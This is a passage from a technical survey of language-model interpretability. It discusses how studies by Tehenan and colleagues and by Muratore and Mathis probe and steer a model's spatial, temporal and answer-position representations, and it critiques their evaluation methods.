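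These low scores don't show that the model has no timeline. Huang and colleagues accept coordinates within two degrees but describe no such tolerance for years, so an answer of 1939 instead of 1940 would probably count as a failure. A better measure would be how far the answer moved towards the source's birth year. Side effects need the same care as they do for cities. If an edit makes a laureate 50 years younger, the date of the prize may have to change too, or the model could be describing someone who won before being born.

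### Steering "left" and "above"

The location of an object in a short text is easier to edit coherently, because no country or language has to change with it. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The dataset has 61 objects and six basic relations. Linear probes on the activation just before the full stop identified the relation almost perfectly.

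That accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond the wording, since a predictor that detects the word "above" would also be nearly perfect. Tehenan and colleagues rely more on the geometry. In a real space, "left" and "right" should be opposite directions, and "above and left" should be the sum of "above" and "left". Both relations held almost exactly once they reduced the activations to three dimensions, but much less consistently in the full activations. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, layer 24 scored 0.96 for left and right, 0.45 for above and below, and 0.11 for in front and behind.

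Wording could explain part of this. "To the left of" and "to the right of" differ by one word, while "in front of" and "behind" share no words. A sentence about something above and to the left of a table contains both relation words, so activations that recorded only those words might also equal the sum of the activations for "above" and "to the left of". The similarity between the composed relations and such sums averaged 0.99 in three dimensions but 0.40 in the full activations.

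To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added them to its activations and checked whether the output expressed the intended relation. They concluded that the model relies on this part of its activations for its predictions. However, they scored success by lexical match, which only checks whether the expected words appear in the output. An edit could therefore pass by changing the model's representation so that the cup is above the table, or just by making the word "above" more likely.

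The study's best defence is that the same few directions support opposites and combinations, which six unrelated labels wouldn't require. Asking the question in reverse would test this more directly. After an edit that puts the cup above the table, the model should complete "The table is ... the cup" with "below". If the edit had only made the word "above" more likely, the model would still tend to write "above". A further test could add a third object, so that the model has to combine the edited relation with one stated in the text.

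Muratore and Mathis ran a comparable test on multiple-choice questions. They wanted to edit the position of the right answer in the list of options, such as second or fourth, without copying its letter label. They therefore examined 44 pairs of prompts in which editing the position and copying the letter lead to different outputs. For example, if the right answer in the source prompt is the fourth option, labelled D, and the other prompt labels its fourth option A, editing the position should produce A, while copying the letter should produce D.

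DAS produced the letter at the source's position in 77.3% of these pairs and the source's own letter in 5.3%. When the whole activation was copied, the figures were 45.5% and 13.6%, respectively. So the DAS edit mostly transferred position, which a score based on matching letters between the prompts could not have shown.

Muratore and Mathis then changed the labels without retraining the edits. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned edit moved the answer to the right position in all 150 test pairs. When the edited prompt used digits as labels, success fell to between 45% and 49%, compared with about 32% for random directions, even though the model answered 95% of such questions correctly without edits. They infer that the model doesn't rely only on the edited directions when the labels are digits.
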